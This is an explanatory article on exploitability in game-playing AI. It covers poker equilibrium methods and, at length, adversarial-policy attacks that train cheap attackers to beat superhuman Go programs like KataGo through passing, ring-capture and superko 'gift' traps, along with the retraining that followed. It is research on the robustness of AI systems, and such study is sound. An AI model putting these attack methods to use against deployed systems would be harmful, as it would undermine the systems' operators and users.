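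Later methods have improved on such results. Fan and Farina report over 15% lower exact exploitability than tuned versions of PPO, magnetic mirror descent and two other methods in three games of this size. In Kuhn poker, Yu and colleagues found that NashPG did as well as the other methods they tested. It did as well or better in Leduc poker and the abrupt versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. A table-based solver can find an equilibrium of these games, so the remaining errors come from how the networks learn, not from the goal itself.

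### When fixed moves are enough

In ordinary 3×3 Dark Hex, some programs learned an exact equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues found that PSRO, the population method from the previous section, reached one in some training runs but failed in others with the same settings. PSRO did poorly in the abrupt version of Dark Hex and in both versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe.

One likely reason is that the first player in ordinary Dark Hex can always win without randomising, despite the hidden pieces. PSRO trained its players with DQN, which learns fixed moves, so PSRO could randomise only by choosing among several such players before the game. Abrupt Dark Hex has a game value of about 0.38 for the first player, which requires randomised play because two fixed strategies always produce the same result in a game without dice or cards.

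Rudolph and colleagues verified the winning strategy by calculating its exact average result against an opponent who picks every move at random. The strategy won every time. A random opponent has some chance of playing any possible sequence of moves, so if it can never beat the strategy, no other opponent can either. The average has to be exact because a sample of games could easily miss the one sequence that beats the strategy.

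The strategy must also win ordinary Hex on the same board, where both players see all the pieces, because a blind opponent could by luck make the same moves as one who sees them. Self-play methods can therefore find perfect play in a game with perfect information, at least on nine cells.

Larger games with perfect information can be difficult even when the solution is simple. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, shows who is winning. The player to move loses against perfect play if every column has an even number of ones, and can otherwise force a win. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move is losing.

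Bei Zhou and Søren Riis reported in 2022 that AlphaZero-style programs could learn Nim on small boards, but that learning slowed dramatically as the boards grew. In Nim, changing the size of any one heap turns a losing position into a winning one, so two positions that look almost identical can have opposite results. A position's resemblance to earlier ones is therefore little help to a network in judging it.

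### Winning more from weak opponents

An unexploitable player can still win a lot from opponents who make costly mistakes. Visitors to a public website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus. Bowling and colleagues ranked everyone who had played at least 500 hands by their results on half of their hands, then measured their results on the other half. Cepheus won 87 milliblinds a hand from the best fifth of these players and 225 from the worst fifth.

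But a player who adapts to an opponent's mistakes can win more. PULPO's developers accepted higher exploitability in return for better results against weak programs. PULPO won the 2010 competition's bankroll event, which rewarded total winnings against all other entrants, although it was almost three times as exploitable as Hyperborean.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, measured this trade-off in Kuhn and Leduc poker. One of their Kuhn opponents bets only with the king, the highest card. The equilibrium strategy they used breaks even against it. A best response wins 0.25 chips a hand, partly by always bluffing with the jack, because the opponent folds every queen.

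AlphaExploitem reads a record of earlier poker hands against the same opponent and adjusts its play. It trained against strong past versions of itself, a wider range of older versions, and a set of weak, hand-coded players. Against the eight weak players in Leduc poker, it won an average of 1.10 big blinds a hand, while an equilibrium player won 0.41. The best responses to these opponents would have averaged about 1.53.

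The program's winnings fell to 0.54 big blinds a hand when the researchers hid the earlier hands from it, so about half of its profit came from adapting. With those hands visible, it did equally well against twelve weak players it had never met in training, winning 1.16 big blinds a hand compared with the equilibrium player's 0.53.

Murgoci and colleagues also report that AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player in Leduc poker, and they take this as evidence that it had not become weak. This is a lenient test, because an equilibrium player doesn't look for mistakes to exploit. They didn't train an attacker against AlphaExploitem or compute its exploitability. Nearly all their test opponents also followed a fixed strategy, so the results don't show how AlphaExploitem would fare against an opponent who plays badly on purpose at first, then switches strategy to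 exploit its adjustments.

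## How did weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs?

Researchers froze a program and trained an attacker against it until the attacker could provoke the same kind of mistake in nearly every game. The most successful attack gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. The attacker otherwise plays so poorly that novices can beat it. A human expert who studied its games learned to beat several top programs the same way, unaided by a computer.

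### A robot that wins lying down

The approach comes from contests between simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took programs that other researchers had trained with self-play, kept them fixed, and trained new opponents to beat them. They called such an opponent an *adversarial policy* and the fixed program its *victim*.

In one contest, a humanoid robot has to run past a second robot, the blocker. The runner had trained against old versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. An attacker playing the blocker trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long, and never learned to stand up. It lies on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner falls over even though the attacker never touches it. The attacker won 86% of its games, while a normal blocker won 47%.

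Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by replacing the blocker's position in its input with a typical starting pose. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the attacker 99% of the time. So the attacker had been winning because of what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in this contest, so strange behaviour alone was not enough.

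The attack worked less well in sumo, where a robot loses if it falls. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normally trained opponents did. None of these robots was superhuman, so a stronger program might still have been safe from this kind of attack.

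### The first attack on a strong Go program

Timbers and colleagues used a similar method on a DeepMind replica of AlphaZero. Their attacker searches ahead, using the victim's own network on the victim's turns. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move.

It is unclear whether this victim was superhuman. Nobody had tested it against people, and outsiders couldn't, because DeepMind had not released it. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with human players indirectly, through other programs. One comparison put it among the world's top 300 players, another between the top 100 and just below the best human, and a third slightly above Lee Sedol. For their own attack they chose KataGo, which is public and, in their view, far stronger than any human when it uses search.

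### How the attacker learns

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed and assumed that the attacker could run it on any position, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but could not read its parameters. The attacker could influence the game only by making legal moves.

The attacker trains much as KataGo did, except that it plays against the victim instead of itself and learns only from its own turns. If it also learned from the victim's turns, it would partly become a copy of the victim.

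The search needed a larger change. KataGo's normal search uses its own network to guess both players' moves, which makes sense in self-play. But suppose the attacker considers a trap that has one obvious refutation. A search that expects a sensible reply will find the refutation and drop the trap, even if the victim would never play it. The attacker's search therefore handles the two players differently:

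- On its own turns, it picks the next move to examine with the same kind of formula as KataGo.
- On the victim's turns, it draws a move at random from the probabilities that the victim's network gives.

This method correctly predicts a victim that doesn't search, but underestimates one that does. Wang and colleagues also ran the victim's full search at each victim turn in the attacker's search. This is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so they used it only in some tests.

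The researchers started the attacker from a random network, hoping this would encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player. But a random player loses to KataGo every time, so it could learn almost nothing from wins and losses alone. It could still learn from lost games because, like KataGo, it also trains to predict the final score and the owner of each point.

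The attacker also began with easier victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so the attacker could start against an early one and move to the next once it won more than half its games. After the attacker reached the strongest network, the victim began to search, with 2 visits per move at first and eventually 131,072. The attacker had to win 75% of its games before each increase. The main attacker went through 28 such stages.

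This process could have produced a program that was simply better at Go than KataGo, which Wang and colleagues did not want to count as an attack. They looked for an attacker that needed much less training than KataGo and lost to players KataGo would beat. Their attacker's network was also small, needing about 1/48 as much computation per position as the strongest victim's.

### The passing attack

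The first version of their paper, from November 2022, described an attacker that won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network at the time, which played without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker secures one corner of the board and scatters stones across the rest, where KataGo is much stronger. The scattered stones would not survive if play continued, but KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes without capturing them. The attacker passes too, and the game ends.

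An example with made-up numbers shows how the attacker can win. Suppose Black, the attacker, holds 70 points in the corner and has 40 stones scattered elsewhere. White has 80 stones, and the other 171 points are empty but connect to stones of both colours.

| | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If both players pass now | 70 + 40 = 110 | 80 + 6.5 = 86.5 |
| If White first captures the scattered stones and keeps the area | 70 | 291 + 6.5 = 297.5 |

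In the first case, the 171 empty points count for neither player. In 250 sampled real games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points just before losing by 86.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search would rank around the top 100 in Europe, roughly the level of a weak professional. Yet very simple scripts could also exploit its passing. One script played random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as possible and passed whenever that would win. It won 45% of its games as White, mostly because of the komi. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to a script that picked its moves completely at random.

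### Were these real defeats?

Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won easily. Critics therefore argued that the attacker had won on a technicality. On this view, KataGo had learned to stop playing when a sensible person would, which is useful in a program that plays against people.

Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo lost under rules it had trained with and was set to use. Wu told them privately that games under those exact rules made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting variants whose differences don't matter here. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, so it could have learned to play differently under each set. KataGo also has settings for playing under human conventions, including one that encourages friendly passing, but the researchers had switched them off.

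The critics could still say that KataGo had rarely met such positions in training, so its network had little chance to learn that passing in them loses. They could also point out that a little search is enough to reveal this. The attacker's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move. It rose back to 88% when the attacker simulated KataGo's search exactly, but this version won only 8% at 16 visits, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

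Exploitability depends on the rules, because the rules determine who wins. Under the rules KataGo was using, these were real losses, and its network without search was almost as exploitable as a program can be. The losses don't show that KataGo would lose a game scored the way people score one, or that it has a weakness when used with search, as it normally is.

Wang and colleagues then patched the victim so that it could not pass until its only remaining moves were inside territory the opponent could never take. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits. The passing attacker lost every game against the patched program.

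The patch created a new weakness. In a standoff called a *seki*, whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should pass, but the patched program has to move. In a separate run, an attacker that started from an early KataGo network learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one. Researchers therefore have to test an attack on the original program too to show that it doesn't depend on the patch.

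### The cyclic attack, move by move

Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the patched program, starting again from a random network. The new attacker wins by capturing a *cyclic group*, a connected group of stones that forms a loop around other stones. This attack doesn't rely on any scoring convention, because the captured stones leave the board.

A Go expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

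1. The attacker, White, plays poor moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo already puts its own chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
2. At move 20, White starts to build a small, square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere White plays close to the edges, so KataGo comes to dominate the centre.
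3. KataGo's stones close into a ring around the small group. From move 74, White uses the supposedly dead stones to help surround the ring from outside. This takes more than 100 moves, and KataGo often doesn't respond.
4. At move 189, KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. It plays elsewhere, and the ring can no longer escape.
5. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot recover from the loss.

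KataGo had many chances to save the ring. Pelrine says any human playing at KataGo's normal level would easily find the saving moves, and even someone with a few months' experience might. But KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture.

Losing a large ring usually decides the game by a wide margin. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of sample games, lists eight wins for the attacker against the patched program with 4,096 visits, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points. The attacker also loses heavily when its plan fails, because it has given up most of the board. Its two listed losses were by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

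### How often it works

The attacker used 600 visits per move in all these matches.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
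| Original KataGo | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The attack works about as well on the original program as on the patched one. Extra search helps KataGo but doesn't stop the attack, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end home computers. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the true win rate behind the 72% could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

The attacker did no better, and possibly worse, when it searched with more than 600 visits. This suggests that its strength comes from predicting KataGo's mistakes rather than from reading far ahead.

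This attacker took much more computation to train than the first, about 2,223 processor-days, or 14% of what went into KataGo. That percentage is probably too high, because the researchers used a low estimate of KataGo's computation. Most of the attacker's computation went into running the victim's long searches. The attacker trained on about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

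Early in training, the attacker won through various captures in which Pelrine could see no consistent plan. After 220 million training steps, it was trapping large groups that had few liberties, usually without a ring, but this worked only against victims that did not use search. Rings became its main method after about 270 million steps, but it could not beat programs that searched well until nearly 500 million steps. By then it was setting traps that took more moves to complete.

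The attacker also makes mistakes. Pelrine examined ten games it lost, and in all of them it had got KataGo to build a ring or something very close to one. In four, the attacker could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let KataGo save the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones, although its moves could also have been ordinary ways of finishing a game it was winning.

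The attack needs space as well. On boards smaller than 12×12, the attacker doesn't build the cyclic structure and doesn't win.

### Other programs have the same weakness

Wang and colleagues then tested the attacker, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other AlphaZero-style programs. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%).

Even these low win rates are notable, because a novice would normally have no realistic chance of winning a single one of these games. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 search steps per move, a setting at which a weaker version had beaten top professionals. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it kept planning for moves that its opponents didn't make.

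The low rates therefore don't show that the other programs are much safer, because an attacker trained directly against them might do far better. People have since used the ring attack successfully against both programs, and against the Go programs FineArt and Sai.

### Novices beat the attacker, and an expert copies it

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, according to the researchers' *Human games* page. He beat the earlier passing attacker by more than 250 points with each colour.

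The attacker was at somewhat of a disadvantage in those games, because its search modeled Wang's replies as KataGo's. The copy on the public Go server, which earned a novice's ranking, had the same disadvantage with its opponents. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped much. The attacker did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo, and it relies on mistakes that people don't usually make.

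Pelrine tested whether the method would work for a person. He studied the attacker's games, then played without computer assistance against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program on the public KGS server. Its operators had no connection to the research team. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. He also captured a ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

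He then gave the same program head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would win virtually every game against any opponent. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's stones surrounded the ring by move 141, but left so many gaps that the program could easily have saved itself. It didn't, and resigned at move 227.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 visits. The attack is thus a general plan that a person can adapt to different games and programs, since a fixed sequence of moves would fail against a program that played even slightly differently.

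Wang and colleagues point out that the attack is more of a threat to private programs because an attacker can learn a weakness from a public program and then use it on a program whose network they have never accessed.

### How exploitable was KataGo?

The match results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The game value is then 1 for one colour and 0 for the other, an average of 0.5. KataGo with 4,096 visits won 2.7% of its games. If it played each colour equally often, its exploitability was at least

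0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473

A program that always resigned would have an exploitability of 0.5, the highest possible. On the scale used earlier, where a loss counts as −1, both numbers double.

The published results don't give the split between colours for these 1,000 games. The sample games at this setting include wins for the attacker as both Black and White, so it doesn't depend on having one particular colour. The split also matters less than one might expect. Only games in which KataGo had the colour favoured by perfect play count towards the bound, since with the other colour it cannot do worse than the game value. KataGo won just 27 games in total. Even if it had the favoured colour in only 100 games and won all 27 of them there, the bound would be

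(1 − 0.27) / 2 = 0.365

With ten million visits, KataGo lost 72% of its games, which gives a lower bound of 0.22 on its exploitability if the colours were balanced. The sample was small, so the bound could plausibly be as low as 0.08 or as high as 0.34. The attacker had never trained against so much search, and a better one might win more often, so the extra search didn't necessarily halve KataGo's exploitability.

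### Is KataGo still superhuman?

Wang and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman. The rating behind that label measures results against ordinary opponents, which the attack didn't change. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse their games. As far as the researchers know, nobody had used either of these weaknesses to beat it.

Elo ratings make no sense once the attacker is included. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, and the novice who beat the attacker would be rated higher still.

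Another objection is that the contest was unfair to KataGo. The attacker played about a million games against opponents that never learned from their losses. No human professional has faced anything similar, and a frozen copy of one might have exploitable habits too. Wang and colleagues make a related point about ratings on public servers, where people can play an unchanging program repeatedly and adjust to it.

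This is a good reason not to conclude that people are less exploitable than KataGo in general, but it is less convincing as a defence of KataGo's play in these games. A professional might have subtle habits that an opponent could exploit after a million games, but would not keep losing a huge group that a beginner could save.

The researchers also constructed a position in which KataGo, playing Black, has several separate groups and can win by following a rule that people find easy. If White plays between two of the groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two others. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. The position looks nothing like one from a real game, so this result doesn't show that KataGo is exploitable, but it does show that the program can be worse than an ordinary player at a simple task.

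"Superhuman" therefore accurately describes KataGo's results against people who play normal Go, but it doesn't mean that KataGo plays every position at least as well as a human, or that no human can beat it. The outcome of a match between the 2022 version and a strong player would depend heavily on whether the player had studied the attack.

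## Why did the Go programs miss the danger, and did retraining help?

KataGo's network probably learned ways of judging groups that work on ordinary shapes but fail on large loops, which rarely appeared in its training games. Retraining on such loops stopped the original attacker and corrected most of KataGo's earlier misjudgments. But researchers then trained new attackers that beat the retrained programs, usually with another version of the same trap.

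### What KataGo predicted while it was losing

In the games it lost to the cyclic attacker, KataGo's value estimate of over 99% often collapsed only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues scored these predictions with the penalty

−log p

where p is the probability that KataGo gave to the player who went on to win. An estimate of 50% costs 0.69 whoever wins. An estimate of 99% costs only 0.01 if it is right, but 4.6 if it is wrong. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo's average penalty in its lost games was unusually high for most of the game. It came close to the level of ordinary self-play games only 40 to 50 moves before the end. In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. The attacker's own estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

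Search doesn't easily correct the error, because the same network evaluates every position the search reaches. If a line of play stops short of the capture, the network still rates it as a win, and it rates a move that would save the ring as a wasted turn. In the games Wang and colleagues sampled, traps seemed to work against KataGo with search only when the capture was at least three moves away. The ring attack can easily meet this condition, since the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

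### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu offered an explanation in an online discussion in early 2023. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer updated every point on the board using that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore mostly travelled one point per layer. Wu suspects that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. At each stone, the network would add that stone's liberties to the total from its eastern neighbour and pass the result west, and it would keep a second total running east in the same way.

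This works for a row of stones, or a group with branches, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. In a ring, the totals can keep circulating. For 12 stones with one liberty each, the table compares the count at a stone in the middle of a row with the count at any stone in a ring.

| Layers of passing | Count in a row of 12 | Count in a ring of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
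| 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 12 | 13 |
| 12 | 12 | 25 |
| 20 | 12 | 41 |

Both groups have 12 liberties, but after 20 layers this method counts 41 for the ring. A group with 41 liberties would be in no danger. The example is much simpler than a real network, and Wu says his account may be wrong in its details.

A correct method would have to track where each liberty came from. Wu thinks this is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity, and that large loops are too rare to make it worthwhile. He estimates that large loops that aren't safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

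Another participant doubted that this was the full explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, since KataGo fails specifically when there is a large loop. In many of the misjudged positions, the error disappears when he edits the board to break the loop, even if the inner group remains surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that a convolutional network and scarce data were together the main reason.

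However, KataGo's network can gather information from the whole board within a single layer, which Wu describes in the Go Magic interview as one of his first improvements. Wang and colleagues also mention that a hand-written routine gives the network liberty counts, because Go programs sometimes overlook an immediate capture of a very large group. Neither addition necessarily prevents the error, because a summary of the whole board doesn't identify which liberties the network has already counted, and a group's current number of liberties doesn't show whether it will survive a long fight.

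The usual rule of thumb for judging an eye, which looks at its four diagonal points, also fails for a group that loops back on itself. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, both eyes look false, but the group is alive. Wu says this fools people at first too, although they usually learn the idea quickly once someone explains it.

### Evidence from inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its final output. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a gap in it. They broke the ring by moving a stone or swapping the colours of one or two. These changes did not affect the best move or the safety of any group, and they altered the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently.

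The clearest difference was in layer 26, which has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. In two or three channels, the numbers changed across the entire board when the ring was broken. The same channels stood out when Wang and colleagues kept the ring intact and compared the original network with one that had trained on cyclic positions. The contrast was fainter when the ring was safe anyway. It disappeared in a control test, where the ring was already broken and the researchers changed an irrelevant stone.

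So retraining and breaking the ring affect the same part of the network, which supports Wu's view that the loop itself causes the error. But the original and retrained networks already differ noticeably by about layer 21, and Wang and colleagues caution that layer 26 may reflect the problem without being its source. The comparison also doesn't show what these channels compute, so it can't confirm that the network counts liberties more than once.

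### Would a different kind of network avoid the error?

If passing information from neighbour to neighbour is the problem, a network that connects distant points directly might avoid it. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this idea in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* by training a Go program with a *vision transformer*. Their network divides the board into patches of two by two points, and each layer lets every patch use information from every other patch. It learned only from its own self-play games, so it couldn't have copied the error from KataGo's games. With 65,536 visits per move it played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals.

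The transformer had the same weakness. The original cyclic attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% even at 65,536 visits.

The error also appeared on a much smaller 11×11 board. The researchers constructed a position that Black can win, but the transformer, with 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's estimated chance fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

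The error can therefore occur without a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that their transformer had only 16 layers and that a much deeper one might do better. The 11×11 result makes this less likely, since a small board should require less depth.

A mixture of the two designs looked more promising. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. The paper compares it with a convolutional network that also had ten blocks. Both had to defend 24 positions that already contained circular patterns, taken from Wang and colleagues' games. Each network played every position 30 times, according to *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and ResTNet in 24%. ResTNet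 did better from all 24 positions, though it lost between none and half of its games, depending on the position.

The networks also predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. In these positions, ResTNet's mean squared error was 1.07, much lower than the convolutional network's 2.58. But predicting 0 for every point would give an error of at most 1, so ResTNet's predictions were still no better than that.

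The drop from 70% to 24% may overstate how much protection ResTNet's design gives, because the attacker in this test had never trained against ResTNet. The same attacker seemed almost harmless against Tseng and colleagues' transformer until it could adapt. The earlier ResTNet paper leaves the design of new attacks to future work.

### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the cause and suspect self-play. A program that only plays copies of itself, which are equally strong and evaluate positions the same way, may have little reason to explore unusual plans, and this would produce a blind spot rather than cycling.

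The transformer's training history fits a blind spot better than it fits cycling. Its vulnerability developed early and showed no sign of decreasing. Stronger versions tended to be more vulnerable to the original attacker, as did stronger versions of a convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison. If the programs had been cycling, we would expect the vulnerability to come and go.

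Self-play can't be the whole explanation either, because a network trained without it can also misjudge rings. The two networks that Ju and colleagues tested on cyclic positions had learned from a million games between strong human amateurs, and the convolutional one still lost 70% of its games. The rings were already on the board, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could have led the network into such a position from the start. Training on human games probably leaves the same gap as self-play, since large loops are rare in both.

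Programs can also misplay a difficult corner opening called the Flying Dagger if their training games lack positions from it. Early versions of KataGo played it badly, and Wu fixed this by adding positions from the opening to the training games by hand. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without those positions, and it lost one of its games against a professional largely because it misplayed the opening. They asked him to avoid it in the next game, and the transformer won.

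### Retraining KataGo on cyclic positions

Wu used the same remedy against the ring attack. In mid-December 2022 he began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. He spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. As Go players online found more kinds of cyclic positions, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

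Retraining worked well against the original attacker, which had won every game against KataGo when KataGo played without search. By May 2023 the attacker won only 5.9% of games against the latest network without search, and none of 400 when that network searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks. It went on to win 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 with 100,000 visits. It had also become more specialised, since its win rate against the 2022 version fell from 97% to 56%.

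Tseng and colleagues' next cyclic attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which the researchers took as a sign that retraining had left fewer ways to attack. In February 2024, Wu added positions from these games to KataGo's training. By May, that attacker's win rate had fallen to 3%.

The researchers then trained the attacker mentioned earlier, which captures a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits and 75% at 4,096 visits.

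To a person, these attacks are all the same trap, and someone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop the others. The simplest defence is to capture the group inside the ring before losing the ring itself. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a test called human robustness, which all the retrained programs failed. A program fails if, at some point in a game it lost, a player of ordinary skill could have taken over and reliably won.

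Retraining made some of the traps harder for a person to set. Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten earlier programs by hand, needed more than 20 attempts to copy the first of these two attacks against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. But he succeeded with the oblong ring on his third attempt, against the same network at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

One attacker found a trap that doesn't involve a ring. Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original attacker, which had not yet settled on rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. They estimate that 64 visits were enough to make this network superhuman in ordinary play.

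The attack exploits positional superko, the rule against repeating an earlier board position:

1. KataGo has a stone that the attacker could capture, and adds a second stone next to it. This is the "gift", because KataGo gains nothing from it.
2. The attacker captures both stones by playing a single stone.
3. KataGo now needs to capture that stone. Doing so would restore the board to how it looked before the gift, so the rule forbids it.
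4. An attacking group that had seemed dead comes back to life, at great cost to KataGo.

KataGo had trained with superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves those rules forbid. But when the gift is made, the forbidden capture is still two moves away. Wu found that changing the superko rule made no difference to the network's predictions in such positions. He suggests that the network had overgeneralised. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where the gift is usually harmless because the moves come in a different order and the rule doesn't apply.

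The gift attack and the ring attack probably both work because a rule of thumb fails in a situation that training rarely covered. But the gift attack is much easier to prevent by searching, because the damage always follows within a few moves. The attacker's win rate dropped sharply once KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could copy the attack by hand when KataGo used a single visit, but not when it used 256 or 512.

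Retraining also worked quickly. After Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, the attacker lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to preserve its strength in normal games, so they devoted only a small part of its training to the attack. Tseng and colleagues trained it against the attack more intensively. Starting from the 2022 version, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. When KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the attacker and the rest were against itself.

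Each new defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained with, when it used 256 visits. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. Forgetting was therefore not the main problem. The final defender still lost 59% of its games to a newly trained ninth attacker at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536.

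The attackers all used rings, but the rings varied in size, location and especially the group inside. The ninth attacker tended to use a small, diamond-shaped inner group. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the network's learning didn't carry over smoothly from one variation to the next.

The ninth attacker also worked against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. It won 66% of games when the network used 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. This network and the program the attacker had trained against had been retrained in different ways, but both were still vulnerable to the same attack.

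The researchers also trained two attackers without using any of the intermediate defenders. One surrounds an elongated ring of KataGo's stones while leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. KataGo could save the ring by capturing one of them, but instead connects two parts of the ring and fills its own last liberty. This attacker won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. The other attacker, which begins the game by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

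The nine rounds seem to have made it harder to find attacks that work against a lot of search. But an attacker's progress in training is hard to predict, and one that has stopped improving may not have reached its limit. The original attacker improved little for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that beat KataGo at high visit counts.

The final defender was more robust but weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 version of KataGo won 66% of its games against it when both programs used 4,096 visits.

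### Did the defences make attacks more expensive?

Tseng and colleagues compared the computation used to train each attacker with the computation used to train its victim. A processor-day below means one day on one V100 graphics processor. Each attacker's total includes the computation used to train any earlier attackers it started from.

| Victim | Attacker's training, in processor-days | As a share of victim's training | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
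| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| Final defender after nine rounds | 7,337 | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2,632 | 467% | – | 78% |

The table puts the original attack at 10% of KataGo's training compute, compared with the 14% that Wang and colleagues reported, because the later paper uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The table omits two of the attacks that needed less compute. The gift attacker used 6% as much training compute as its victim, and the attacker with the elongated ring used 5%, but both worked mainly at low visit counts.

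Retraining on cyclic positions did make KataGo harder to attack. The May 2024 attacker took about 65% more computation than the original and won less often. But anyone who already had the May 2023 attacker needed only another 293 processor-days to produce the 2024 one, or 0.7% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. Wang and colleagues had roughly estimated that a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network might take 10,000 processor-days. The May 2024 attacker did much better than this estimate would suggest, even though the network it attacked had received more training on cyclic positions.

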